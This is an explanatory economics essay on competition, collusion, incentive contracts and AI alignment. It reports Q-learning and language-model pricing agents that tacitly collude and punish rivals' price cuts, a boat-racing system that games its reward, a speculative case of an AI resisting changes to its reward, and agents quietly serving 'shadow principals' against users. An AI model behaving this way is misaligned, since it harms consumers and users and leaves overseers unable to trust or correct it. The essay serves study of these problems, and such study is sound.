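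The two arguments do share a step. Smith added up the value that each person's capital produces and concluded that people who maximise their own part also maximise the total. In a competitive equilibrium, the value of what firms add is *p*·*q*₁ + … + *p*·*q*ₘ. Each firm makes its own term as large as possible, so the total is as large as it can be at those prices. Smith's addition failed for the tannery that fouls the river and the manufacturer whose rivals the law keeps out, and the theorem's assumptions exclude both cases. Unlike Smith's argument, the assumptions also connect prices to what people want, so that maximising the value of output leaves no way to help one person without hurting another.

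The theorem leaves out most of Smith's explanation of the merchant's behaviour. Smith's merchant traded at home because he could watch his partners there and take them to court. In Arrow and Debreu's economy, everyone delivers what they promised, so courts and monitoring are unnecessary. The theorem takes for granted many of the market institutions that make it safe to trade.

The theorem also treats goods and technology as fixed. Blaug argued that Smith admired commercial society because it grew, and that he did not think in terms of efficiency in the modern sense. Growth and efficiency can conflict. A patent allows an inventor to overcharge, which is inefficient once the invention exists, but without the prospect of a patent she might not have invented anything. The economist Joseph Schumpeter therefore thought that an economy that always made full use of its resources might do worse in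 the long run than one that never did. Lipsey argued that economists cannot even define the efficient allocation of research until the results are in, because firms can't calculate the odds of discoveries that nobody has made, and competing firms with the same information often place different bets.

Vilks holds that by about 1970, economic theory had refuted the idea that free competition leads to a social optimum. Theory had indeed refuted the universal principle that students took from Samuelson's textbook, but the invisible-hand claim is conditional. The theorem establishes that the claim is true under at least one set of conditions, if "socially useful" means only Pareto efficient. How well the claim describes markets that do not meet those conditions is an empirical question, and growth is a large part of the evidence. Blaug quotes Baumol and Charles Wilson, who wrote that industrial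 economies are "the envy of other nations" because of their growth, not their static efficiency.

The theorem also leaves out much of what people ordinarily mean by competition. In equilibrium, no baker cuts his price to win customers from the shop across the road, because he takes the price as given and can already sell as many loaves as he wants. Smith was interested in the rivalry before prices settle.

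## Competition: why profit depends on serving buyers, and how sellers escape it

Smith described that rivalry in *Of the Natural and Market Price of Commodities*, a chapter in Book I of *The Wealth of Nations*. A good's *natural price* is just enough to pay the rent, wages and profit needed to bring it to market, at their ordinary local rates. Its *market price* is what it actually sells for. Smith counted ordinary profit as a cost because the seller could have earned it in another trade. The 2 that a loaf costs the baker therefore includes his own living.

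Suppose bread sells for 3 a loaf and bakers need only 2 to stay in the trade. The extra profit leads other people to build ovens, and their additional loaves bring the price down. If too many do this and the price falls to 1.80, some bakers leave and it recovers. Smith wrote that prices are "continually gravitating" towards the natural price, which here is 2. The newcomers only want the extra profit, but they compete it away by baking more bread.

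This requires what Smith called "perfect liberty", under which people can change trades as often as they please. He thought the market price could stay above the natural price for centuries but would seldom stay below it for long. A baker who is losing money can usually stop baking, but someone who wants to start may be prevented from doing so.

Smith listed several things that keep newcomers out of a market. Merchants who supply a distant market may hide their high profits. A dyer who finds a way to make a colour from materials that cost half as much as usual may keep the secret for life. Some French vineyards have soil that nobody can reproduce. Guild privileges and apprenticeship laws limit the number of people in a trade. These barriers differ in the harm they do. The dyer's profit rewards him for an improvement, and the high price of the wine rations something scarce, but guild privileges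 make goods scarce by keeping out people who could have produced them.

### How the number of sellers affects the price

Smith compared monopoly with free competition. Cournot's model covers the cases in between. Suppose *n* identical firms each choose how much to sell, every unit costs *c*, and the price *P* adjusts until buyers take the total quantity *Q*. The *elasticity of demand*, ε, is the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 percent.

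A firm that sells one more unit gains *P* − *c* on it. But the extra unit lowers the market price by *P*/(ε*Q*), and the firm loses that amount on each of the *Q*/*n* units it already sells, a total of *P*/(*n*ε). It stops expanding when the gain equals the loss, which gives

(*P* − *c*)/*P* = 1/(*n*ε).

The left-hand side is the *markup*, the share of the price that exceeds cost. The table uses a cost of 2 and an elasticity of 2.

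| Firms | Markup | Price |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 4.00 |
| 2 | 25% | 2.67 |
| 10 | 5% | 2.11 |

The second firm lowers the price by 1.33, and the next eight together lower it by only 0.56.

Like the herders who shared a pasture, each firm ignores what its extra output costs the others. But in the bread market, buyers gain what sellers lose, and some people who could not afford bread can now buy it.

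Markups depend on the substitutes available to buyers and the way firms compete, as well as on the number of firms. A single seller facing an elasticity of 4 has the same 25 percent markup as two sellers facing an elasticity of 2, so good substitutes can restrain a monopolist. In 1883 the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand pointed out that if firms choose prices and sell identical goods, each can take the whole market by charging slightly less than the others. Two firms are then enough to bring the price down to cost.

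### Survival without calculation

Few bakers could state the elasticity of demand for bread. The American economist Armen Alchian argued in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950) that this may not matter, because competition selects among firms whatever their owners are thinking. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, only one of which had petrol stations. An observer who knew which road it was could predict where travellers would still be driving later, although none of them had planned well.

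Suppose three bakers have costs of 2, 2.30 and 2.80 per loaf because of habits they have never examined. At a price of 2.50, the third runs out of money. If the first then expands and the price falls to 2.10, the second does too. The survivor behaves as if he had carefully minimised his costs. Software stopped Gode and Sunder's random traders from trading at a loss, and bankruptcy imposes a similar limit on real firms.

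Alchian said that a firm survives by making positive profits, which need not be the largest possible. If no baker in town has a cost below 2.30, a baker with that cost will do well. So will a protected monopolist with a cost of 2.80 who sells at 4.50. How strictly selection eliminates high-cost firms therefore depends on how much competition they face.

Later theorists found that market selection can also favour the wrong firms. Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner, in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis* (1999), studied firms that face random gains and losses. A profit-maximising firm pays out its spare cash to its owners, so a run of bad luck will eventually bankrupt it. A firm that hoards cash gives its owners less but may survive indefinitely. After a long time, nearly all the survivors may be firms that did not maximise profits. Lawrence Blume and David Easley, in *Optimality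 and Natural Selection in Markets* (2002), found that selection favours profit-maximisers when firms can grow only by reinvesting their earnings. Even then, the economy need not become efficient, because prices change as firms grow and shrink. If firms can raise money from investors, profit-maximisers may lose their advantage.

Economists have measured how much selection contributes to productivity, the output a business gets from its inputs. In *Aggregate Productivity Growth* (2001), Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and C. J. Krizan studied American manufacturing between 1977 and 1987. About half of productivity growth came from improvements within existing plants, about a quarter from new plants replacing those that closed, and the rest from changes in the market shares of surviving plants. In American retailing in the 1990s, they found that almost all productivity growth came from more productive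 shops replacing less productive ones. The shares depend on the method and the period, but both studies suggest that much of productivity growth comes from customers moving to better businesses.

But a business can be profitable without being productive. In *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency* (2008), Foster, Haltiwanger and Chad Syverson compared plants that make simple products, including bread. Differences in demand affected which plants survived more than differences in productivity did. New plants also charged less than established ones, so studies that measure output by its sales value underestimate new plants' contribution to productivity. Competition also removes less productive plants slowly. Syverson reported in a 2011 survey that a plant near the top of the productivity ranking in a typical American manufacturing industry makes almost twice as much from the same inputs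 as one near the bottom.

### Conspiracy and patience

Sellers who cannot keep rivals out may try to collude with them. Smith wrote that people in the same trade "seldom meet together, even for merriment and diversion", without the conversation ending in a conspiracy against the public. He thought no law consistent with liberty could prevent such meetings, but he opposed laws that encouraged them, such as one requiring a public register of everyone in a trade. He observed that merchants, who live close together in towns, can combine more easily than farmers scattered across the country. Where no guild could bind its members, he expected a conspiracy to last only as long as every trader wanted it to.

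A simple model shows when every trader would keep to an agreed high price. Suppose *n* sellers with the same costs sell identical goods at the monopoly price. Together they make a profit of Π in each period, so each gets Π/*n*. A seller who slightly undercuts the rest gets nearly all of Π for one period. The others notice and price at cost from then on, so nobody profits again. Economists call the threat of this response a *grim trigger*.

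Let δ be what a seller would accept today in place of 1 in the next period. Keeping to the high price is worth

Π/*n* + δΠ/*n* + δ²Π/*n* + … = Π/(*n*(1 − δ)).

This is at least as much as the Π from cheating if

δ ≥ 1 − 1/*n*.

Two sellers need a δ of at least 0.5, five need 0.8 and ten need 0.9. Cheating is more tempting when there are more sellers, because each gives up a smaller share of the profit to take all of it.

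The length of a period, which is how long a cheat can undercut the others before they respond, matters even more. At an interest rate of 10 percent a year, δ is 0.91 if rivals take a year to respond, and up to 11 sellers can sustain the high price. If they respond within a day, δ is 0.9997, and the formula allows about 3,800 sellers.

Nobody expects 3,800 bakers to fix the price of bread. The formula assumes that they have settled on a price, can spot a cheat immediately, and believe everyone will carry out the threat to punish cheating. Many lower prices, including cost, satisfy the same condition, so the theory shows which prices could last but not which one sellers will reach. Agreeing on a price used to require the kind of conversation Smith described, but pricing software may be able to do without it.

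### Software that keeps prices high

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated sellers that learned to set prices by trial and error. Using a method called Q-learning, each seller stored estimates of how much profit each price would bring in the long run, given the prices both sellers charged in the previous period. With two sellers and 15 possible prices, each seller had 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 estimates and updated one after every period. It usually chose the price with the highest estimate but sometimes chose one at random, which it did less often over time.

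The programs could not communicate, and nobody had told them to collude or explained how the market worked. They still earned 70 to 90 percent of the extra profit that perfect collusion would have brought. When the researchers made one program cut its price, the other cut its price in response, and both then gradually returned to the high price. These punishments are better evidence of collusion than the high prices alone. Programs that gave little weight to the future priced close to the competitive level, as the theory predicts.

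Learning took about 850,000 periods in a typical case, or nearly 600 days if sellers set a price every minute, although prices began to rise much earlier. Substantial collusion also survived with three or four sellers, but whether algorithms collude depends on the product and the algorithm. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, paired seven other learning algorithms in a market for identical goods, where the cheaper seller gets every customer. After ten million periods, 25 of the 28 pairings were near the competitive price.

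German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017, provide evidence from a real market. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) could not see which stations had bought the software, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in behaviour, such as more price changes per day and quicker responses to rivals. To account for possible differences between stations that adopt and those that don't, they predicted each station's adoption from adoption by the rest of its brand.

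Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, summarise the results. Adopting the software raised a station's margin by about 15 percent on average. In areas with two or three stations, margins rose by almost 40 percent if all of them adopted it, and Assad and colleagues found no increase if only some did. Stations without local competitors did not gain. They should have gained too if the software had simply been better at judging demand, so the pattern points to weaker competition. Where every station had adopted it, stations became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to match an increase.

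A German law that requires stations to publish their prices probably helped. Publication lets drivers find cheap petrol, much as phones let Kerala's fishermen find buyers, but it also lets software detect a price cut at once. The study's main weakness is that it infers which stations adopted the software. It also does not show whether neighbouring stations used the same program.

### Language models as sellers

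Language models do not need hundreds of thousands of periods to learn. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) credits Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer with the first experiments in which language models set prices autonomously. Prices rose above the competitive level with every version of the instructions the models received, though the wording affected how far they rose.

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such collusion would survive when sellers differ, as they do in real markets. The study used the open model DeepSeek-R1 and varied the model's patience by telling it how far ahead to maximise profit.

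| Sellers | Price above competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient models | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more market data than the other | 7% |
| One language model, one Q-learner that keeps learning | 8% |
| One larger and one smaller model | 21% |
| Three patient models | 36% |
| Four patient models | 11% |
| Five patient models | 3% |

Most differences between sellers weakened collusion, but a difference in model size did not. The larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed. The formula in which each extra seller makes collusion harder only determines whether a high price can last, so it does not necessarily conflict with the figure for three sellers. More sellers also lower the competitive price, which may leave more room for collusion to raise it. With five sellers, the models could no longer coordinate within the experiment.

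Bichler and colleagues found that the information given to a model matters as much as the choice of model. In their market for identical goods, models given the full history of their rivals' prices kept their own prices well above cost. Prices moved close to cost when models received only summaries of their own results and revised their prices less often. Separate tests in a market for differentiated goods suggested that hiding rivals' prices and summarising the history made the most difference, although results varied widely between runs.

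In one of their runs, a high price arose without an agreement. A simple program raised its price by one step after any sale and lowered it after a period without one. From the third period, the language model matched that price exactly. Because the two then split the customers, the simple program kept making sales and raising its price, and the model kept following, until both reached the highest allowed price in period 21.

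These are still laboratory markets. Keppo and colleagues note that large-scale field data don't exist yet because companies have only recently begun using language models to set prices. Real sellers can also lose to better software. In Bichler's experiments, a learning algorithm that priced just below the language model took 71 percent of the profit.

### What competition law can reach

The largest cases so far concern shared data. RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Announces Court Win in Continuing Antitrust Lawsuit Against RealPage* (2026), landlords gave the company private data on their rents, discounts and vacancies, and it used several methods to get them to accept its suggestions automatically. Normally, a landlord who doesn't know what rivals actually charge may cut the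 rent to fill a flat. The authorities allege that the software removed that pressure.

In November 2025 the US Justice Department proposed a settlement under which RealPage would stop using competitors' private data to recommend current rents, train its models on private data only if it was at least 12 months old, and remove or redesign features that limited price cuts. The company would pay no damages and admit no wrongdoing, Newsday reported. By July 2026 the Justice Department had also proposed settlements with four large landlords. The states' case against RealPage continues, after a court refused to dismiss it in the autumn of 2026. Law360's *Judge Gives Final OK To $360M In RealPage Class Deals* reports that a federal judge in Tennessee approved settlements worth about $360 million for renters who sued dozens of landlords.

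Courts have distinguished lawful from unlawful pricing software by whether it pools competitors' private data. Skadden's *Algorithmic Pricing Decisions Have Favored Defendants* describes a California case that Yardi, another supplier of rental software, won because its program did not combine such data. According to Linklaters' *Pricing tools in the crosshairs*, British regulators announced in March 2026 that they were investigating three hotel chains suspected of sharing sensitive information through a data company.

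Keppo and colleagues see their results as support for the RealPage case, because unequal access to data weakened collusion. But they took data away from only one seller, whereas the settlement restricts it for everyone. Bichler's experiments are closer to the settlement, but they hid all of a rival's prices, while landlords can still see each other's advertised rents.

None of this covers two sellers whose separate programs watch public prices and learn to keep them high. Clark and Ershov point out that most competition law targets communication between rivals, and these sellers don't communicate. According to Wiggin and Dana's *2025 antitrust round up*, California now bans using a common pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy and coercing others into adopting the price it recommends. Two programs that never share anything would probably fall outside both bans.

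Clark and Ershov suggest that regulators could test pricing programs in simulated markets before sellers use them, and flag any that punish price cuts. Such a test would be easier than proving what a group of executives intended, but it could also flag a petrol station's program that matches a rival's cut simply to compete. With language models, regulators would also have to test the complete system rather than just inspect the model and its instructions, because Bichler and colleagues found that the same kind of model could price high or low depending on how its user had set it up.

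### Profit from inattentive buyers

Sellers can also profit from what buyers overlook, and competition may not stop them. Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson explained why in *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (2006).

Suppose a hotel room costs 100 to provide and parking costs the hotel nothing, but the hotel charges 40 for parking and doesn't disclose the fee until guests arrive. Half the guests forget to ask about parking and pay the fee. The other half expect it and spend 10 on a taxi instead. The hotel earns an average of 20 per guest from parking, so competition drives the room price down to 80. Forgetful guests pay 120 in total, and attentive guests pay 90, including the taxi.

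An honest hotel could offer free parking, charge 100, and advertise that its rivals charge 40 for parking. But a forgetful guest who sees the advertisement can now take a rival's room at 80 and pay 10 for a taxi, spending 10 less than at the honest hotel. The honest hotel has then paid to educate its rivals' customers, so hidden fees survive even though no hotel makes more than an ordinary profit. The fees also waste money, since half the guests pay for taxis while hotel parking spaces stand empty.

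Field evidence suggests that the sums are large. In an experiment on the ticket site StubHub, Thomas Blake, Sarah Moshary and colleagues (2021) found that shoppers who saw the fees only at checkout spent about 20 percent more than those who saw the full price from the start. Liran Einav, Benjamin Klopack and Neale Mahoney studied subscribers who had to decide whether to renew when they got a new payment card. In *Selling Subscriptions* (2023), they estimated that inattention raised sellers' revenue by 14 percent to more than 200 percent, depending on the service. Regulators have challenged some of these practices. Newsroom America reported in September 2026 that Amazon would widen payments under a $2.5 billion settlement over how it enrolled people in its Prime subscription and handled cancellations.

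Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe, thinks AI could make buyers harder to exploit. In notes that Cowen published in *The economics of agents* (October 2026), Collison argues that companies can put far more thought into a sale than their customers can, as when they offer overpriced insurance at the end of a booking. A personal AI agent could compare policies, cancel forgotten subscriptions and research every purchase for hours. Collison expects this to reward companies for making better products. He is less sure who would gain overall, because people who forget to cancel currently subsidise those who remember.

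The hotel example shows how those gains and losses could fall. Suppose agents reduce the share of guests who forget the fee.

| Guests who forget the fee | Room price | Forgetful guest pays | Attentive guest pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80 | 120 | 90 |
| 30% | 88 | 128 | 98 |
| None | 100 | – | 100 |

Guests who get an agent save money, but those without one pay more than before, and those who were already attentive lose their discount. Hidden fees disappear only when attentive guests would do better at the honest hotel, which here happens once fewer than a quarter of guests forget. If agents became good at avoiding the fee by finding parking nearby for 2, the share of guests who forget would have to fall below 5 percent. Agents that only help their owners avoid hidden fees could therefore make those fees persist for everyone else.

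Collison's argument also assumes that the agents will be on the buyer's side. He suspects that the companies supplying them will win by taking that side, but buyers may find it hard to tell whether an agent has favoured a particular seller. Sellers may also learn to manipulate honest agents. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites work by Affonso in which platforms and sellers independently learned to exploit the biases of AI shopping agents, harming consumers without any agreement. Cowen added that merchants' own agents may collude in ways that the law can't easily detect and the merchants never intended. He expects such collusion to be unstable, with some prices rising for a while and then falling suddenly when it breaks down or a new seller enters.

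## Contracts: paying people to act for others

Whether an agent will act in its employer's interest is an old question. In 1784 Smith added a history of trading companies to *The Wealth of Nations*. Many of these companies belonged to shareholders who left the business to directors, who were "the managers rather of other people's money than of their own". Smith did not expect directors to watch over this money with the "anxious vigilance" of partners in a private firm. Partners could lose their whole fortunes if the firm failed, while shareholders could lose only their shares, and most took their dividends without trying to understand the business. Smith thought "negligence and profusion" would follow. The South Sea Company, for example, sent eight whaling voyages to Greenland and made money on one.

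Smith allowed that joint-stock companies could succeed without a monopoly in banking, insurance, canals and water supply. Managers in these trades could follow a routine, and it is easier to check whether someone has followed a rule than whether he has shown good judgement. Smith complained that most of Oxford's public professors had "given up altogether even the pretence of teaching". He blamed salaries that did not depend on their work, and colleagues who tolerated one another's neglect.

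People remained suspicious of companies long after Smith. Kay (2015) recounts in *Limited liability led to limited care for other people's money* that limited liability spread when railways needed huge amounts of capital. Smith was too pessimistic about what companies could manage, but their owners still face the problem he described.

### How much to pay for results

A *principal* delegates a task to an *agent*. The principal usually can't see how hard the agent works, only the results, which also depend on luck.

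Suppose a baker hires a woman to run a market stall in the next town. The stall's weekly profit is *y* = *e* + noise, where *e* is her effort, measured by the profit it brings on average. The noise is luck, such as the weather, and has mean zero and variance σ². She dislikes effort *e* as much as losing *ce*²/2 in money, so each extra unit is more tiring than the last. The baker pays her *a* + *b*·*y*, a fixed salary plus a share of the profit.

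An extra unit of effort earns her *b* and costs her *ce*, so she works until *e* = *b*/*c*. A larger share makes her work harder, but it also exposes her to more luck. In the version of this model in Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, that risk costs her *rb*²σ²/2, where *r* is her aversion to risk. The baker has many stalls and doesn't mind the risk. The surplus for the two of them is therefore

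*b*/*c* − *b*²/(2*c*) − *rb*²σ²/2,

which is largest when

*b* = 1/(1 + *rc*σ²).

The salary *a* only divides this surplus, as the price of the loaf did.

Suppose *c* and *r* are both 0.01, and luck typically moves the weekly profit by 100 in either direction, so σ² = 10,000. Then *rc*σ² = 1, and her best share is one half.

| Her share of profit | Effort | Cost of effort | Cost of risk | Surplus |
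|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 25 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 18.8 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 25 |
| 0.75 | 75 | 28.1 | 28.1 | 18.8 |
| 1 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 0 |

A fixed salary insures her completely but gives her no reason to work. If she keeps the whole profit, she works as hard as an owner would, but the risk she bears cancels the entire gain from her extra effort. If the baker could see her effort, he could pay her a fixed wage for an effort of 100, and the surplus would be 50. Half of that surplus is lost because he can't see how hard she works.

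If she didn't mind risk, the best share would be 1, so the baker could rent her the stall for a fixed fee and let her keep the profit, provided she had enough money to survive a run of bad weeks. He could also measure her work better by comparing her takings with those of neighbouring stalls to allow for the weather. If this halved the typical effect of luck to 50, her best share would rise to 0.8 and the surplus to 40. He should be willing to spend up to 15 a week on that comparison.

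Smith's directors had very small shares. A director who owns a hundredth of a company gains £1 when he saves it £100.

The formula predicts weaker incentives where results depend more on luck. In *The Tenuous Trade-off between Risk and Incentives*, Prendergast (2002) reported that workplace data tend to show the opposite. Prendergast argues that firms in predictable settings can tell workers what to do and check that they do it, while firms in uncertain settings leave the decisions to workers and pay them for results. The stall fits this account, since a baker who doesn't know what will sell in the next town has good reason to let the seller choose the stock.

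Corgnet and Hernán-González's *Revisiting the Trade-off Between Risk and Incentives* studied such decisions in a laboratory, changing only the noise. When noise increased, principals raised fixed pay and lowered performance pay, as the theory predicts. But agents produced substantially more in the noisy setting, despite their weaker incentives. The theory therefore predicted how principals would set pay better than how hard agents would work.

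### Windscreens at Safelite

The evidence is better for the model's simpler prediction, that people produce more when their pay depends on their output. Safelite, the largest installer of car glass in the United States, paid its installers by the hour until 1994. Over the next year and a half it moved them to a piece rate, which averaged about $20 per window, with a guaranteed minimum of about $11 an hour. *Performance Pay and Productivity* (Lazear, 2000) found that output per worker rose by 44 percent.

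About half of this increase came from the same people producing more. The rest came from the company hiring more productive installers and perhaps keeping more of its best ones. An hourly wage pays fast and slow installers the same, so fast installers gain more from a piece rate.

In his 1996 working paper, Lazear separated the two effects by comparing each installer's output before and after the switch, which he could do because most had worked under both systems. He reported gains of 36 percent overall and 20 percent for a given worker, but these are differences in logarithms, equivalent to about 43 and 22 percent. The contribution of new hires is harder to measure. People hired under the piece rate installed 3.00 windows a day, compared with 3.17 for those hired earlier, but they also had less experience. Because output rose quickly with experience, Lazear judged the newcomers to be better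 installers.

Workers and owners both gained, since a typical installer's pay rose by about 10 percent, roughly half as much as his output. The new managers who introduced the piece rate might have raised output in other ways, but installers switched at different times, so Lazear could account for changes that affected the whole company in a given month. The evidence that the piece rate increased effort at Safelite is therefore convincing. The effect may not carry over to companies whose output is harder to count, and Lazear wrote that the evidence does not show "that piece rates are good".

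Piece rates also give an installer a reason to rush. When an installer fitted a windscreen badly, Safelite made him replace it on his own time and pay for the new glass. This worked because a bad job usually led to a broken windscreen fairly soon, and the company knew who had fitted it.

### Jobs with several tasks

The effects of a bad lesson are hard to trace. Holmstrom and Milgrom used the dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores to explain why many employers pay a fixed salary even when they have a good measure of performance.

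Suppose a teacher divides her time between basic skills, which a test measures perfectly, and curiosity, which nobody can measure. An extra hour on either is worth 1 to the school. A bonus for test scores leads her to spend more time on basic skills, but the extra work tires her, and she spends 0.6 fewer hours on curiosity for each hour she adds. The school gains 1 and loses 0.6, so the best bonus is 0.4 per hour's worth of results. If an hour on curiosity were worth 2, the school would lose 1.2 for every 1 it gained, and it would be better off with no bonus.

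This result doesn't depend on luck or on the teacher's aversion to risk, but it does assume that she will do some work without a bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom assumed that people enjoy working up to a point and, within that limit, are willing to divide their time as the employer asks. A strong bonus gives the teacher a reason to favour the test instead. Some critics of incentive pay go further and argue that it can weaken people's good motives.

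Their school example is a ninth-grade geography teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who in 1989 gave students the answers to a statewide test of basic skills to improve her own performance rating. This is weak evidence for the theory, because it is a single case of cheating and doesn't show that teachers neglect what tests leave out.

Fast-food restaurants are a better comparison because the work is much the same whoever owns them. McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30 percent of their restaurants and franchised the rest. A franchisee paid the chain at most 10 percent of sales, while the manager of a company-owned restaurant typically got no bonus for sales or profit. Holmstrom and Milgrom explained that a franchisee loses part of her restaurant's value if she lets it run down, so she can have a strong incentive to increase sales without neglecting the restaurant. A salaried manager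 with the same incentive might increase this year's sales in ways that harm the restaurant later. The pattern fits their theory, but chains don't choose at random which restaurants to franchise, so other differences could contribute to it.

They also suggested designing jobs around what employers can measure. One worker could do the easily measured tasks and earn a large bonus for them, while another did the rest for a salary. If basic skills and creative work can be taught separately, a school could divide them between two teachers in this way.

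### What the contract leaves open

Some things that matter to the parties never get into their contract. An agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas on Tuesday for $200 doesn't cover a hurricane that destroys the crop or peas that arrive rotten, though it looks complete. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives this example and reviews why contracts have gaps. People can't foresee everything, and writing down what they do foresee may cost more than it is worth. They also leave out terms that a court couldn't check.

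A gap in a contract can prevent a worthwhile investment. Suppose a miller could spend time worth 30 learning to make an unusually fine flour, which would be worth 50 to a baker. No court could judge whether the flour was fine enough, so they can't agree on a price in advance and must bargain after she has learned to make it. If nobody else wants the flour and they split its value equally, she gets 25 for time worth 30. She expects this, so she doesn't start, and they lose a gain of 20. Economists call this problem *hold-up*.

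In *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986), Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart treated ownership as the right to decide whatever the contract leaves open. The owner's advantage comes largely from the right to exclude others, which lets her keep the asset if bargaining fails.

Now suppose other bakers would pay 40 for the fine flour. If the miller owns the mill, she can sell to them if talks break down. If the baker owns it, he can dismiss her, keep the mill as she has set it up, and have someone else produce flour worth 40. In either case, a deal between the miller and the baker creates another 10, which they split.

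| Owner of the mill | Miller receives | Baker receives | Miller's gain after spending 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miller | 45 | 5 | 15 |
| Baker | 5 | 45 | −25 |

The miller makes the investment only if she owns the mill. If the baker's preparations, such as developing recipes for that flour, mattered more, he should own the mill instead. Ownership strengthens the owner's incentive to invest but weakens the other side's, so it should go to the side whose decisions the contract leaves out matter more.

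Economists disagree about how much this explains. Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole argued in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts* (1999) that people who can foresee their possible gains and losses can in principle write a contract that does as well as a complete one, even if they can't describe the events that would cause those gains and losses. Such contracts would be elaborate, and real ones seldom look like them. Holmstrom and Milgrom instead explained ownership by the difficulty of measuring work. They cited studies of the electronics industry in which that difficulty best predicted whether a firm employed its own salespeople or used independent ones. Training specific to the firm, which should matter if hold-up were the main concern, had no significant effect. These findings favour measurement over hold-up in one industry, but they are a poor test for mills and factories because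 salespeople own few assets that anyone could hold up.

### Courts, custom and common sense

Most people who sign incomplete contracts manage without elaborate clauses or a change of ownership, because the written terms are only part of the agreement. Courts add terms that the parties would have taken for granted, such as a requirement that delivered peas be edible. Trade customs settle other questions, and shared norms settle many that never reach a court.

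Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of someone hired to carry boxes across a room for a fixed amount per box. Her contract has no term about vases, but if a vase of water appears in her path, she walks around it. She knows that if she broke it, she might have to pay for it, lose the job or damage her reputation, and she would probably feel ashamed. These norms let the employer hire her without listing everything she must not break. She benefits from them too, because she can expect nobody to blame her for unfinished work if the employer locks her out.

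These unwritten terms greatly reduce the cost of hiring people, much as familiar partners and courts made trading at home safer for Smith's merchant.

### Reward functions as incomplete contracts

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, a computer scientist and a legal scholar, used this example to explain a problem in designing AI systems. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to score well under a *reward function*, a rule that assigns a value to each action in each situation. OpenAI trained a system to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for scoring points. It learned to circle round a group of targets, collecting points without finishing the race.

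They argue that a reward function has gaps for much the same reasons as a contract does.

| Gap in a contract | Gap in a reward function |
|---|---|
| Nobody thought of the hurricane | The designer didn't think of the vase |
| Another clause would cost too much to draft | Another case would take too much engineering |
| A court couldn't check the condition | No known method can teach the system to recognise it |
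| The parties plan to renegotiate later | The designers plan to revise the rewards later |

On this view, care alone rarely prevents badly specified rewards, so designers should expect gaps and plan for them, as people who write contracts do.

An AI system has no aversion to risk unless its designers build one in, so the reason for giving the stallholder only half the profit doesn't apply to it. The teacher's problem still applies, because it arises even when nobody minds risk. Designers can easily reward a self-driving car for arriving quickly, but scoring how well it makes room for other drivers is hard. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that a weaker reward for speed may produce better driving overall.

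They also consider rewarding a system for everything its owner cares about, which is the equivalent of renting out the stall. The reward for software that tags photographs on a social network could depend on advertising revenue, the number of users and bad publicity. Google's photo software had labelled Black people as gorillas, an error that would probably have reduced its reward on all three measures. But this broader reward is still incomplete. A company can make money from things that hurt its users, and a system rewarded for the company's full profit would learn to do them.

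People use norms to fill the remaining gaps in a contract. A robot with a reward for moving boxes and no penalty for breakages will knock over a vase in its path. A rule against breaking things would not solve the problem, because whether the robot should break the vase depends on the situation. The boxes might contain medical equipment that injured people urgently need, or the vase might be sacred to those people. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore propose building systems that can predict what a community would condemn in a given situation and treat that condemnation as a penalty.

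Progress on the two parts of this proposal has been uneven. Language models trained on enormous amounts of human writing can usually predict that people would object to a broken vase. Making a system give that prediction enough weight is a separate problem. Employers can fine or dismiss a careless worker, and many workers would feel guilty even without a penalty. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield accept that outside penalties are difficult to transfer to AI, and suggest building in something like the effect of guilt.

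The analogy is weaker where economists assume that the agent has aims of her own. The stallholder wanted leisure before she met the baker, but an AI system's aims come from its training. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield reply that a conflict can still arise when the trained aims differ from what people want. A capable system might then resist a change to its reward, and its designers might in effect have to compensate it, as a principal pays an agent to give up an old contract. They acknowledge that this part of their argument is speculative.

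Later papers have used the analogy in several ways. *Learning from Learning Machines* (2020) treats a complete contract as the ideal form of alignment and takes up the point that human contracts are almost never complete. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025), which cites the original paper, proposes guiding alignment by the agreements that the people affected would accept.

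Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, ask who the principal is when the agent is an AI. The user rarely builds the agent, so it may also serve what Stocker and Lehr call "shadow principals", such as its developer, a platform or advertisers. Suppose insurance policy A would save a user $10 more than policy B, but B's insurer pays the agent's supplier a $15 commission. A supplier interested only in its own income would set up the agent to recommend B.

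Stocker and Lehr do not measure how often this happens. They argue that users and regulators need ways to detect it, and warn that people may check an agent less as they come to trust it.

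## Monitoring and reputation: making cheating unprofitable

Buyers often can't check what they are getting until they have paid. In *The Market for "Lemons"*, Akerlof (1970) showed that this can stop trade altogether, even when every possible sale would benefit both sides.

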